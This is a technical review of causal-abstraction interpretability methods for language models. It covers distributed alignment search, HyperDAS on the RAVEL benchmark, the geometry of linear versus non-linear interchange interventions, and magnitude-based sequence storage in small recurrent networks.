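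Arad and colleagues report significant gains over DAS across tasks and models. The table supports this for RAVEL, where both methods gain between 8 and 12 points on average. On the carry, the orthogonal method does no better than DAS. The gains on the multiple-choice questions are between 0 and 4 points, and I would give them little weight because there are only 110 training examples and 50 private test questions. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2, for the benchmark's science questions or for its task of identifying the indirect object in a sentence.

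The same results include a featurizer with reconstruction error, a sparse autoencoder. On RAVEL with Llama, the baseline that selects among its features scored 64 for continent, 50 for country and 55 for language, well below plain DAS. Replacing the whole hidden vector scored 53, 47 and 47. The autoencoder's lower scores do not show that reconstruction error is the cause, since its features were also learned without information about the task.

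It isn't obvious that greater expressive power explains the gains on RAVEL, where the method scores almost the same with and without the MLP. A tanh applied to each rotated coordinate is also an invertible function within a block. If the method inverted it exactly, every complete swap would be the same as with the rotation alone, so any benefit would have to come from the tanh's effect on training or from the lack of an exact inverse.

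The description of the MLP supports the same reading. If the MLP operates only during training, the featurizer that the organisers scored may be little more than a rotation with a better training procedure. Plain DAS can miss good rotations, as the gap between left equality and both equalities in the hierarchical equality results suggests. In that case, the RAVEL results would be stronger evidence about how to train DAS than about non-linear encodings in Llama.

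Arad and colleagues also warn, citing Sutter and colleagues, that a non-linear featurizer may be able to find almost any feature, including ones the model does not contain. They compare this with the problem of probing classifiers, small networks that learn to predict a property from hidden states and may memorise the answers instead of detecting anything the model uses. The private test set gives some protection against memorising particular examples, but none against a featurizer that has itself learned to compute the variable, because it would do just as well on new examples.

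Using a network with random weights would directly test whether the featurizer has learned the variable on its own, since such a network has not learned the task and any high score must come from the featurizer. The organisers report no such control. Their circuit-track results include a random baseline, but their causal-variable results include nothing comparable. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to show that a featurizer isolates a variable in the model rather than learning it itself.

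## Letting a hypernetwork choose the location and the subspace

The researcher has to decide where in the network to apply the alignment map, whether it is a rotation or a stack of coupling layers. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called its residual stream. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them, so the researcher must choose both a layer and a token position. Ordinary DAS trains a separate map for each combination of layer, position and concept. Covering 32 layers, five positions and 23 concepts would take 3,680 training runs, not counting any search over intervention sizes.

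Most researchers shorten the search with the rule of thumb that a model gathers information about a person or city at the last token of the name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that this rule fails for some names and replace it with a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another function. Theirs takes a short English description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and returns the token positions and the subspace to swap. One hypernetwork can handle many concepts, but the researcher still has to choose the layer.

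### The RAVEL benchmark

Sun and colleagues trained and tested HyperDAS on RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that the shared task's questions about cities come from. RAVEL has 23 attributes in total across five types of entity: 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. The city attributes are country, language and continent, which the shared task used, and timezone, latitude and longitude.

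A base prompt asks for one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". The source prompt mentions another entity and need not ask for anything, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Suppose a method proposes a subspace for continent. Swapping it from the source into the base should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The same swap on the base prompt "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. For an attribute A, RAVEL has a score for each requirement:

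- Cause is the share of swaps that produce the source entity's value when the base prompt asks for A.
- Iso is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged when the base prompt asks for some other attribute, averaged over the other attributes.

The Disentangle score is their mean:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big].$$

Cause and Iso are both forms of IIA, since the algorithm predicts a change for Cause and no change for Iso. Huang and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that does nothing gets a perfect Iso score, a Cause score near zero and a Disentangle score of about 50 per cent. Disentangle scores in the low fifties are therefore poor.

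Plain DAS trains only for Cause, and on RAVEL its subspaces include too much. When Huang and colleagues swapped the subspace that DAS had found for continent, the timezone changed too in 62 per cent of cases. Their remedy, multi-task DAS, adds a penalty for each attribute that should have stayed the same. With n attributes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*),$$

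where both kinds of term are the usual DAS cross-entropy, with the source's value as the target in the first and the base's value in the second.

On Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS had a Disentangle score of 65.6 on unseen prompt templates and 60.1 on unseen entities. Plain DAS scored 57.3 and 56.5, and replacing the whole vector scored 39.5 and 40.5, which is worse than leaving the vector unchanged. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The difficulty therefore probably doesn't come from any one training objective, although all five methods are linear and looked only at the last token of the name.

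### From a description to a swap

If the base prompt is "Vienna is in", the source prompt is "I love Paris" and the description is "the country of a city", a successful swap makes the target model continue the base prompt with "France".

Like the language model it examines, the hypernetwork is a transformer. It has eight blocks, each with three attention modules. Attention updates a token's vector using a weighted average of other vectors. One module attends to the other tokens of the description, another to the target model's hidden states for the base prompt, and the third to its hidden states for the source prompt. The hypernetwork can use hidden states from every layer of the target model, including layers after the one where the swap takes place. After the final block, the vector e at the last token of the description encodes the concept and information about both prompts.

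HyperDAS then scores every pair of a base token and a source token. For base token i and source token j, it joins their two hidden states at the chosen layer, compresses the result to the width of a single state, and compares it with e through 32 attention heads. Each base token also gets a score for staying as it is. A softmax turns the scores of a base token into positive weights that add up to 1. If $G_{ij}$ is the weight on source token j and $G_{i0}$ the weight on no change, the replacement for base token i is the mixture

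$$\tilde h_i = G_{i0}\,h^b_i + \sum_j G_{ij}\,h^s_j .$$

In the example, the token "nna" at the end of "Vienna" should put nearly all its weight on "Paris", and the other base tokens should put theirs on the option of no change.

The subspace comes from a single learned matrix R′ with orthonormal rows, which all concepts share. A small MLP converts e into a vector v as wide as the hidden state, and v defines a Householder reflection:

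$$H = I - 2\,\frac{v v^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

Multiplying a vector by H reverses its component along v and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Only the direction of v matters, because its length cancels. H is symmetric, and applying it twice restores the original vector, so $HH^\top = I$. The matrix R = R′H therefore has orthonormal rows, as R′ does, since $RR^\top = R'HH^\top R'^\top = R'R'^\top = I$. For a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state, R has 524,288 entries, but the MLP only has to produce the 4,096 entries of v.

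With two neurons, let R′ be the single row (1, 0), so that an unreflected swap would replace the first neuron. If the MLP returns v = (1, 2), then $v^\top v = 5$ and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \frac{2}{5}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = R'H = (0.6,\ -0.8).$$

Let the base state be (1, 4) and the source state (6, 1.5). Their difference is (5, −2.5), and its component along R is 3 + 2 = 5. Adding 5 × (0.6, −0.8) to the base gives (4, 0). If the MLP had returned v = (1, 1), R would be (0, −1) and the swap would replace the second neuron, giving (1, 1.5). Without the reflection, the result would be (6, 4).

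The last step applies the usual DAS formula at every base token, with the mixture in the role of the source:

$$h'_i = h^b_i + R^\top R\,(\tilde h_i - h^b_i) = h^b_i + \sum_j G_{ij}\,R^\top R\,(h^s_j - h^b_i).$$

If one weight is 1, this is exactly a DAS swap between two tokens. Smaller weights give partial swaps.

### How much one reflection can change

In two dimensions a reflection can turn any line into any other. In a larger subspace it does much less. Multiplying out gives

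$$R'H = R' - 2\,\frac{(R'v)\,v^\top}{v^\top v},$$

and the correction is a matrix of rank one. Every direction in the fixed subspace that is perpendicular to v stays where it was, and in a 128-dimensional subspace, the size that Sun and colleagues chose, such directions fill at least 127 dimensions. The subspaces for country and for language therefore share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions.

Sun and colleagues collected HyperDAS's vectors v for the city attributes and found that they all point in fairly similar directions, with a tighter cluster for each attribute. Latitude and longitude had nearly the same vectors, which fits the trouble Huang and colleagues had separating them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the clusters might explain how HyperDAS tells concepts apart, because each attribute would then have its own subspace. But swaps for country and language exchange mostly the same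 directions, so HyperDAS must distinguish them through the one or two directions that differ, the choice of tokens, or adjustments that v makes for each pair of prompts.

### A linear subspace that depends on the inputs

For any one pair of prompts, HyperDAS swaps a linear subspace using an orthogonal projection, as plain DAS does, so Sun and colleagues list as a limitation that the method can succeed only if linear features carry the concept. But the subspace depends on the target model's hidden states for both prompts and can differ from pair to pair, which makes the intervention as a whole non-linear in the hidden states.

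The two-neuron example shows how much freedom this gives. The three results, (6, 4), (4, 0) and (1, 1.5), all lie on one circle, with the base state and the source state at opposite ends of a diameter. This holds in general. If δ is the difference between source and base and P is any orthogonal projection, then

$$\big\lVert P\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta \big\rVert = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

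so every complete swap between two tokens ends on the sphere that has the two states at opposite poles. With a fixed R, each pair of states has one predetermined landing point. HyperDAS sets v after it has processed both prompts, and so it can also adjust the landing point to the pair.

The sphere also limits what a swap can do. A swap never moves a state further than the distance between base and source, whereas a steering vector, which is added to the state, can have any length. The correct result can lie outside the sphere. In the earlier example of a network that stores v + q² in one neuron and q in the other, the base was (4, 2), the source was (1, 0) and the correct result was (5, 2), which a coupling layer reached. That point is 2.7 units from the sphere's centre, and the radius is 1.8. No choice of subspace lets a swap between these two states produce it, so HyperDAS is more flexible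 than a rotation but cannot match the coupling layer here.

An input-dependent subspace also gives up some guarantees of an alignment map. A fixed map can extract a variable from a single input, but HyperDAS needs a base–source pair to generate its subspace. HyperDAS would be hard to enter in the shared task. Arad and colleagues accepted scripts that select token positions for each example, but they required one trained featurizer, and a subspace that changes with each base–source pair does not obviously fit that requirement.

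### Results on Llama3-8B

Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with multi-task DAS on Llama3-8B and reported results from the best layer between 10 and 15 for each method. Multi-task DAS always swapped at the last token of the name. They trained HyperDAS either separately for each of the five entity types or once on all of them. They also tested an asymmetric version of HyperDAS and a symmetric one, which must treat base and source tokens alike. The cells give Cause and Iso in per cent, and the last row gives the average Disentangle score from the paper.

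| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | Asymmetric, one model per type | Asymmetric, all types | Symmetric, one model per type | Symmetric, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 47.6 / 92.0 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
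| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 94.5 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 76.9 | 54.8 |

The best version of HyperDAS beats multi-task DAS by 8.7 points on average, with most of the gain coming from verbs (19 points) and cities (15.5 points). The two methods are within a point of each other on Nobel laureates, and HyperDAS has a slightly lower Cause score on both Nobel laureates and occupations. The published average of 80.7 for the asymmetric model trained on all types seems to be an error, because the model's ten cells average 81.7.

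The symmetric model does as well as the asymmetric one on cities and physical objects. Its lower average is mainly due to verbs, where its Cause score is 42.3, against 93.0 for the asymmetric model. When trained on all types at once, it hardly intervenes. Its Cause scores are between 2 and 22 and its Iso scores between 95 and 99, so its score of 54.8 is close to the score for not intervening at all.

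Multi-task DAS used one fixed token, while HyperDAS paired more than one base token with a source token in 53 per cent of cases. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of better subspaces from the effect of swapping at more and better-chosen tokens. An ablation on cities gives some idea of how much each contributes. Without the attention modules that connect the hypernetwork to the target model, the Disentangle score falls from 82.4 to 76.1, still well above multi-task DAS at 66.9. If this removes every route by which hidden states influence v, then v depends only on the description, and the method becomes a fixed linear subspace for each concept with learned token positions. More than half the gain over multi-task DAS on cities would then remain without an input-dependent subspace, and that part would be easier to interpret as a fact about Llama.

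Two other ablations did badly. Swapping the entire vector instead of a subspace gave a Cause of 0.8 and an Iso of 97.4, so the hypernetwork apparently learned to leave the states unchanged. Replacing the transformer with a table of one learned vector per concept gave a Disentangle score of 31.0, compared with 76.1 for the transformer. A table could store whatever vector a transformer would compute from the description of a known attribute, so the gap seems to reflect how the two versions train more than what they can represent.

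Training HyperDAS for one epoch on the country attribute took 468,923 trillion floating-point operations, about 2.4 times the 193,833 trillion for multi-task DAS. Trying three token positions with multi-task DAS would therefore take more computation than HyperDAS. The target model occupies 16 GB of memory. HyperDAS adds 52 GB however many attributes it covers, while multi-task DAS adds 4.1 GB for each attribute. Training all 23 attributes together therefore takes 68 GB with HyperDAS and 110.3 GB with multi-task DAS. Multi-task DAS needs less memory for up to 12 attributes, and anyone short of memory can train its subspaces one after another.

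HyperDAS takes descriptions in ordinary English, so it might be able to find the subspace for a new concept from a description, without further training. The experiments do not test this, because every attribute in the test set also occurs in training.

### How the hypernetwork can cheat

Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful interpretability method may put information into the target model instead of finding it there. An early version of HyperDAS had this problem. Suppose the description is "the latitude of the city" and the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". The intervention should swap the latitude subspace and leave the answer as Austria. The hypernetwork could instead detect from the target model's states that the prompt asks for a country, not a latitude, and put all its weight on no change. Training rewards this because Iso becomes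 almost perfect without any separate subspace for latitude.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt from the first mention of the attribute onwards. The hypernetwork cannot use the hidden states of the masked tokens or select them for a swap. It then has to choose an intervention for "Vienna" without information about which question will follow, and a subspace that mixes latitude with country will fail on some of the questions. The mask works as long as nothing before the attribute reveals the question.

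The soft weights $G_{ij}$ offer another way to cheat. They make the choice of tokens differentiable, but they also let the hypernetwork combine states from many tokens into a vector that belongs to none of them. Sun and colleagues therefore add a sparsity loss. With $S_j = \sum_i G_{ij}$ as the total weight that the base tokens put on source token j, and C source tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\begin{cases} S_j & \text{if } S_j > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

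They multiply this loss by a factor that stays at zero for the first half of training and then rises to 1.5, so the hypernetwork can find a working solution before it must select particular tokens.

Without the sparsity loss, the hypernetwork copies the last token of the source's name into most of the base tokens. If the loss is weighted too heavily, the weights spread across all the tokens, and the resulting states blend them all. This can happen because spread-out weights also avoid the penalty. For example, if ten base tokens each put a weight of 0.1 on each of ten source tokens, every $S_j$ is 1 and the penalty is zero, although HyperDAS has not selected any token. Sun and colleagues describe this regime as closer to steering or editing the model than to interpreting it.

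In an example on occupations, models trained with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much all reached a Disentangle score of about 94 with soft weights, so the training objective did not distinguish them. They differ only at test time, when Sun and colleagues snap the weights to force a one-to-one pairing. A pair of tokens gets a weight of 1 only if its weight is the largest in both its row and its column, and every other base token stays unchanged. Under this rule, the model with too much sparsity loss fails completely and the model with none does poorly.

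Snapping is a useful control because it removes the blending that training allowed, but it may also lower the score considerably. The occupation model in the main results has a snapped score of 74.8. If its soft score was near the 94 of that example, about 19 points depended on blending.

If a variable is located at one place in the network, reading it and overwriting it should involve the same place. Sun and colleagues enforce this in the symmetric version by randomly swapping the order of the base and source states when they score a pair. For cities whose names have three tokens, the symmetric model mostly reads from the last token of the source's name and writes to the last token of the base's. The asymmetric model also reads from the last token, in at least 95 per cent of source prompts, but it tends to write to the second-to-last token.

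Writing to a token where one would not read the attribute can still be a legitimate discovery, since later layers may gather information from several tokens. But a swap from an identical source is then no longer guaranteed to change nothing, because copying part of the last token's state into the token before it alters the network's computation. The headline average of 84.7 comes from the asymmetric model, which scores higher than the symmetric one but is harder to interpret as locating a variable. HyperDAS writes to the city's name in the middle layers, but at layer 29 it often writes to punctuation in JSON-formatted prompts, where nobody had previously found attributes.

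Sun and colleagues separated training prompts from test prompts, but all 3,552 cities and 928 laureates occur in training. A hypernetwork with eight transformer blocks could also learn that Paris is in France, and choose v to push the output towards "France" even where the target model's own representation of the country plays little part. Testing on new prompts about the same cities would not reveal this. RAVEL's split by entity was designed to test such cases, and multi-task DAS scored 5.5 points lower on it than on the split by prompt.

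Sun and colleagues do not report testing HyperDAS on a randomly initialised target network. Their safeguards do not replace this test, because a hypernetwork that respects the mask and pairs tokens one-to-one could still supply the attribute itself. Sun and colleagues cite the risk of false positives, but they published before Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm. RAVEL discards prompts that the model gets wrong, and a random network gets essentially all of them wrong, so an experimenter running the test on RAVEL would have to take the prompts and labels from a trained model and train a new hypernetwork on the random one.

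### What followed HyperDAS

Later work has mostly kept the hypernetwork and dropped the swap. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) simplified the architecture, removing the source prompt and the subspace. Its hypernetwork takes an instruction, such as a request to answer in C++ syntax, and outputs a single vector that is added to the model's residual stream. It was trained on up to about 16,000 instructions. A language model graded the steered answers on a combined scale from 0 to 2, based on how well they followed the instruction and the original prompt and how fluent they were.

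On instructions absent from training, the version that attends to the target model's states scored 0.608 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and a version that received only the instruction scored 0.373. The best earlier method that trains a separate vector for each instruction scored 0.509 on instructions it had trained on. Putting the instruction in the prompt scored 0.762. Access to the input thus makes steering work much better, since the purpose of steering is to supply new information to the model, but it makes the results of an interpretability method harder to trust.

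Several 2026 systems follow this pattern. In *VISTA* (2026), a hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters converts values inferred from a person's survey answers into one vector, which the method adds at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *HyperTransport* (2026) uses an MLP to produce the weights of an intervention on image generators from example sentences. On 167 concepts it had not trained on, it matched a method that fits every concept separately. The evaluation suite *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) groups HyperSteer with FLAS, which trains a network to produce a field of movements through activation space for each concept. None of these systems swaps a variable between two inputs, so their success is evidence that one can control a model but does not show which variables the model uses.

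Work on locating variables has either returned to fixed linear subspaces or tried other kinds of geometry. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and its own local directions, and tests them on *MIB*'s version of RAVEL. Using only the centres, the method scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. Adding the local directions gave about the same scores, so most of the performance seems to come from which region a state falls in. Like a hypernetwork, the regions let the geometry vary across activation space, but the method learns them without supervision and only afterwards selects the ones that match a variable.

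In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) note that HyperDAS automates the choice of location but still requires the researcher to supply an algorithm, a description of the concept, and a curated list of base and source prompts with the correct answer after each swap. Their method needs only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it takes its training targets from the model's output probabilities. They use only linear maps, citing Sutter and colleagues, because a successful non-linear map is weaker evidence than a successful linear one.

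In one test on multiple-choice questions with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, random pairs from all 383 usable prompts, with the model's own probabilities as targets, gave an IIA of 90.8, compared with 91.4 for curated pairs with correct answers. Much of the preparation that HyperDAS needs may therefore be unnecessary on easy tasks. On RAVEL, however, the same method did worse than DAS for every model and attribute that Muratore and Mathis measured. They think this happened because the model's probabilities were spread thinly over the many possible answers.

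## What a non-linear map can find that a rotation cannot

Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, which is enough if a network keeps each variable in its own linear subspace. Otherwise, even a well-trained rotation will miss the variable. A two-neuron network shows how this can happen, and small recurrent networks that memorise sequences are a trained example.

### Two swaps that no single direction gets right

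The following network is an illustration made for this text, not a trained model. Its hidden state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and it outputs 1 if h₂ − h₁² is positive and 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm stores z = h₂ − h₁² in a variable and checks whether z is positive, so swapping z should always give the base the source's output. Consider two pairs:

- Pair A has the base (1, 2), where z = 1, and the source (2, 3), where z = −1. The swap should change the output from 1 to 0.
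- Pair B has the base (0, −1), where z = −1, and the source (1, 2), where z = 1. The swap should change the output from 0 to 1.

A one-dimensional rotation swaps only the component of the state along a single direction, at some angle to the h₁ axis. Four angles give these results:

| Angle | Swapped state, pair A | Output (should be 0) | Swapped state, pair B | Output (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
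| 0° | (2, 2) | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 45° | (2, 3) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 60° | (1.68, 3.18) | 1 | (1.55, 1.68) | 0 |
| 90° | (1, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) | 1 |

Pair A gives the right result only at angles between about −29 and 56 degrees, and pair B only between about 64.5 and 116.5 degrees. Angles 180 degrees apart describe the same direction, so there are no other ranges to check. The two ranges do not overlap, so no one-dimensional rotation fits both pairs.

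The coupling map φ(h) = (h₁, h₂ − h₁²) fits both pairs. Its inverse adds the square of the first entry back to the second. In pair A, φ maps the base to (1, 1) and the source to (2, −1). Replacing the base's second entry with the source's gives (1, −1), which the inverse maps to the state (1, 0), where z is −1 and the output is 0. In pair B, φ maps the base to (0, −1) and the source to (1, 1). The same swap gives (0, 1), which the inverse leaves unchanged. In that state, z is 1 and the output is 1.

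A two-dimensional rotation would also pass both tests, but only because it replaces the whole base state with the source state. If the network had a second output indicating whether h₁ exceeds 0.5, this replacement would change that output too in pair B, whereas the coupling map leaves h₁ unchanged.

Two pairs do not rule out every linear map, however. An invertible matrix that reads along (−2, 1) and writes along (1, 3) takes pair A to (0, −1) and pair B to (1, 2), and both outputs are right. It fails on further pairs because a one-dimensional linear swap takes only one number from the source. With this matrix, that number is 0 for both (1, 2) and (3, 6), so the two sources produce the same swapped state from any base, although their own outputs are 1 and 0. Other matrices have the same problem, because the states that supply a given number form a straight line, and any line with points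 above the parabola h₂ = h₁² also has points below it.

### Curved shapes that a rotation can still swap

A rotation can isolate a variable stored on a curve if the curve lies in a linear subspace that the network uses for nothing else. Suppose a network places the twelve months at equal distances around a circle in one plane, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), and uses that plane only for months. If we swap both coordinates from an April source into a January base, we get April. If we swap only the first, we get (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no month. The same method works for a helix if we swap all three of its dimensions.

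This suggests a general condition. Let x be the variable we want to swap and r everything else about the input that affects the hidden state. Suppose the state is a sum,

$$h(x, r) = f(x) + g(r),$$

and the directions in which f varies overlap with those in which g varies only at zero. Then a linear map can extract the change in f, ignore the change in g, and produce f(x_s) + g(r_b), the state the network would have for the source's x and the base's r. If the two sets of directions are also orthogonal, a rotation can do this. The shape that f traces out makes no difference. Seven weekdays give seven vectors, whose differences span at most six dimensions, so a six-dimensional subspace can hold them in any arrangement.

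The condition is also necessary if every swap has to produce exactly the right state. Changing x alone must then move the state within the swapped subspace, and changing r alone must move it within the complementary subspace. The quantity

$$h(x', r') - h(x', r) - h(x, r') + h(x, r)$$

is a difference between two moves of either kind, so it lies in both subspaces and must be zero. This makes the state a sum. DAS asks for less, because it checks only the output, so a rotation can also succeed when the condition holds only roughly.

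An encoding can break the condition when the variable shares its directions with something else. In the two-neuron example, the state is the sum (0, z) + (h₁, h₁²), but h₁² occupies the direction that z uses. Variables that a network distinguishes only by their magnitude share all their directions.

The state may also not be a sum of separate contributions from each variable. Let p and q each be 1 or −1, and let the state be (pq, q), so that the first neuron stores whether p and q agree, an XOR-like combination. Suppose the base has p = q = 1, so its state is (1, 1). Swapping in p from a source with p = −1 should move the state by (−2, 0), whatever the source's q. The two possible sources with p = −1 differ from the base by (−2, 0) and (0, −2). These differences add up to (−2, −2), which is how the source with p = 1 and q = −1 differs from the base. A linear swap that handles both p = −1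 sources correctly would therefore move the state by (−4, 0) for this third source, which should not move it at all.

One coupling layer cannot isolate p here either, but two can. The state with p = 1 has the larger first entry when q = 1 and the smaller first entry when q = −1, and a shift that depends only on q cannot reverse that order.

### Circles and helices in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that days of the week and months are arranged in circles. Replacing the circular part of the state in early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole state, and it usually worked better than replacing the directions of greatest variance. Engels and colleagues set the rest of the state to its average during these tests because it might otherwise interfere with later computation.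 The result therefore shows that the circle is sufficient to carry the day or month, but not that a DAS swap, which keeps the rest of the base state, would work equally well.

Sutter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, along with Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 study of addition, which describes numbers as points on a helix. Kim goes further and argues that linear interventions cannot work on circular features. That is true of adding a fixed vector, since the step from January to April points in a different direction from the step from April to July. It is not true of swapping a subspace that contains the whole circle.

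Whether the weekdays form a continuous circle is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) measured how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in the state along the weekday ring, and found seven minima, one at each weekday. Position along the ring varied only slightly with time of day, and this variation had no causal effect on the output, whereas on a continuous scale one might expect positions between two days to correspond to times of day. The seven weekdays may therefore be separate states that happen to lie around a ring. The difference doesn't matter for an interchange intervention, because a complete swap only inserts a value from a real source.

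Even when a rotation can swap a variable, a non-linear map is useful for moving it partway between two values. In the example above, the midpoint between January and April is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the circle, where the network represents no month. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that steering in a straight line passes through such regions and produces unnatural outputs, while moving along a curved surface fitted to the activations produces natural ones.

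### Sequences stored by magnitude

The best-studied trained network that defeats a rotation comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. In their repeat task, a network receives up to nine symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 30, then a marker, and has to output the same symbols in order. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) on a million such sequences. A GRU processes one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state,

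$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where u_t is a candidate state computed from the new symbol and the old state. The update gate z_t contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry and controls how much of the candidate enters. After the last symbol, a single vector has to hold the whole sequence. While producing its answer, the network receives each symbol it has just output as its next input.

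Csordás and colleagues first proposed an algorithm with one variable for each position in the sequence. Their version of DAS learns a rotation and assigns each rotated entry to at most one position, so positions can have subspaces of different sizes. Each test exchanged about half the positions at once. They then tried variables that each stand for two neighbouring symbols, exchanging one symbol at a time. Finally, they tried an intervention designed for magnitudes. The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs:

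| Size of hidden state | Accuracy on the task | Rotation, single symbols | Rotation, neighbouring pairs | Magnitude intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks keep each position in its own linear subspace. At 256 entries, the rotation mostly fails on single symbols but succeeds on pairs, so the single-symbol failure happened because the proposed variables were wrong, not because the encoding was non-linear. At 48 and 64 entries, the rotation fails on both single symbols and pairs.

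A rotation might also fail because training in such a small space is difficult. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that do not receive their own outputs while answering. With a 64-entry state, the GRU solves the task and the rotation reached 0.95 on neighbouring pairs, so the method can find linear subspaces in a state of that size. The check does not extend to 48 entries, where the GRU did poorly on the task and the rotation reached only 0.18.

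Inspecting the update gates explained the small networks. In the network with 1,024 entries, individual gates close sharply at different times, which freezes a separate group of entries for each position. In the network with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

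Suppose the symbols a, b and c correspond to three perpendicular vectors of length one, and each position's scale is 0.4 times that of the position before it. The sequence (a, b, c) then has the state a + 0.4b + 0.16c. The largest component identifies the first symbol. Once the network has output a and received it back as input, it can subtract a, which leaves 0.4b as the largest component, and then repeat the process. The factor must be below 0.5, or the later symbols together could outweigh an earlier one. Adding 0.4(c − b) changes the second symbol from b to c and gives a + 0.56c. No subspace contains only the second position, because every position uses the same directions. A swap that includes the directions of b and c also exchanges whatever the first and third positions store there.

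This magnitude code needs only 30 directions, used at different scales. A separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, but the state has only 64 entries. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that can store sequences only in this way, with a scaling factor of 0.4, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy on the task.

Their intervention on the real GRUs follows the same idea. To replace the symbol $i_j$ at position j with a new one, $\hat{i}_j$, it computes

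$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\hat{i}_j] - E[i_j]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where E holds one learned vector per symbol, and g, γ, β and b are learned vectors with one entry for each neuron. With 64 neurons this comes to 2,176 trained numbers. The rotation has 2,016 free angles, plus 640 scores for assigning entries to positions. The magnitude intervention therefore owes its success to its form, since it has no more parameters than the method that failed. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy fell to 21 per cent.

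Unlike DAS, the intervention never uses a hidden state from a source input. It takes the new symbol from the learned vectors in E, so it is closer to steering than to a swap. Csordás and colleagues show that an interchange intervention on their features would give the same result, but this is because those features are the learned vectors for the symbols. The features also do not form an alignment map. For a state with N entries and a sequence of length L, the featurizer returns L + 1 vectors with N entries each. A probe must first read the symbols from the state, and its mistakes cause reconstruction error.

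### Confirmation from outside the map

High accuracy on the magnitude intervention is only weak evidence that a network stores sequences by magnitude. The intervention reaches 0.94 in the GRUs with 1,024 entries, even though a rotation isolates every position perfectly in those networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gates of the large networks also close in order, and a separate decay factor for each neuron can imitate that pattern well enough. The intervention can still fail. It reaches only 0.41 in the 64-entry networks trained without feedback, which a rotation can handle.

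The better evidence for the small networks comes from their gates and from probes, not from the intervention. Inspecting the gates requires no trained map, and the gates suggested the hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state of the 64-entry GRUs. A linear probe recovered 1 per cent of the sequences and an MLP 4 per cent. A new GRU recovered 98 per cent if it received its previous outputs and 25 per cent if it did not. A probe that repeatedly identifies the largest component and subtracts it recovered 97 per cent. All of this fits a code that must be decoded one layer at a time.

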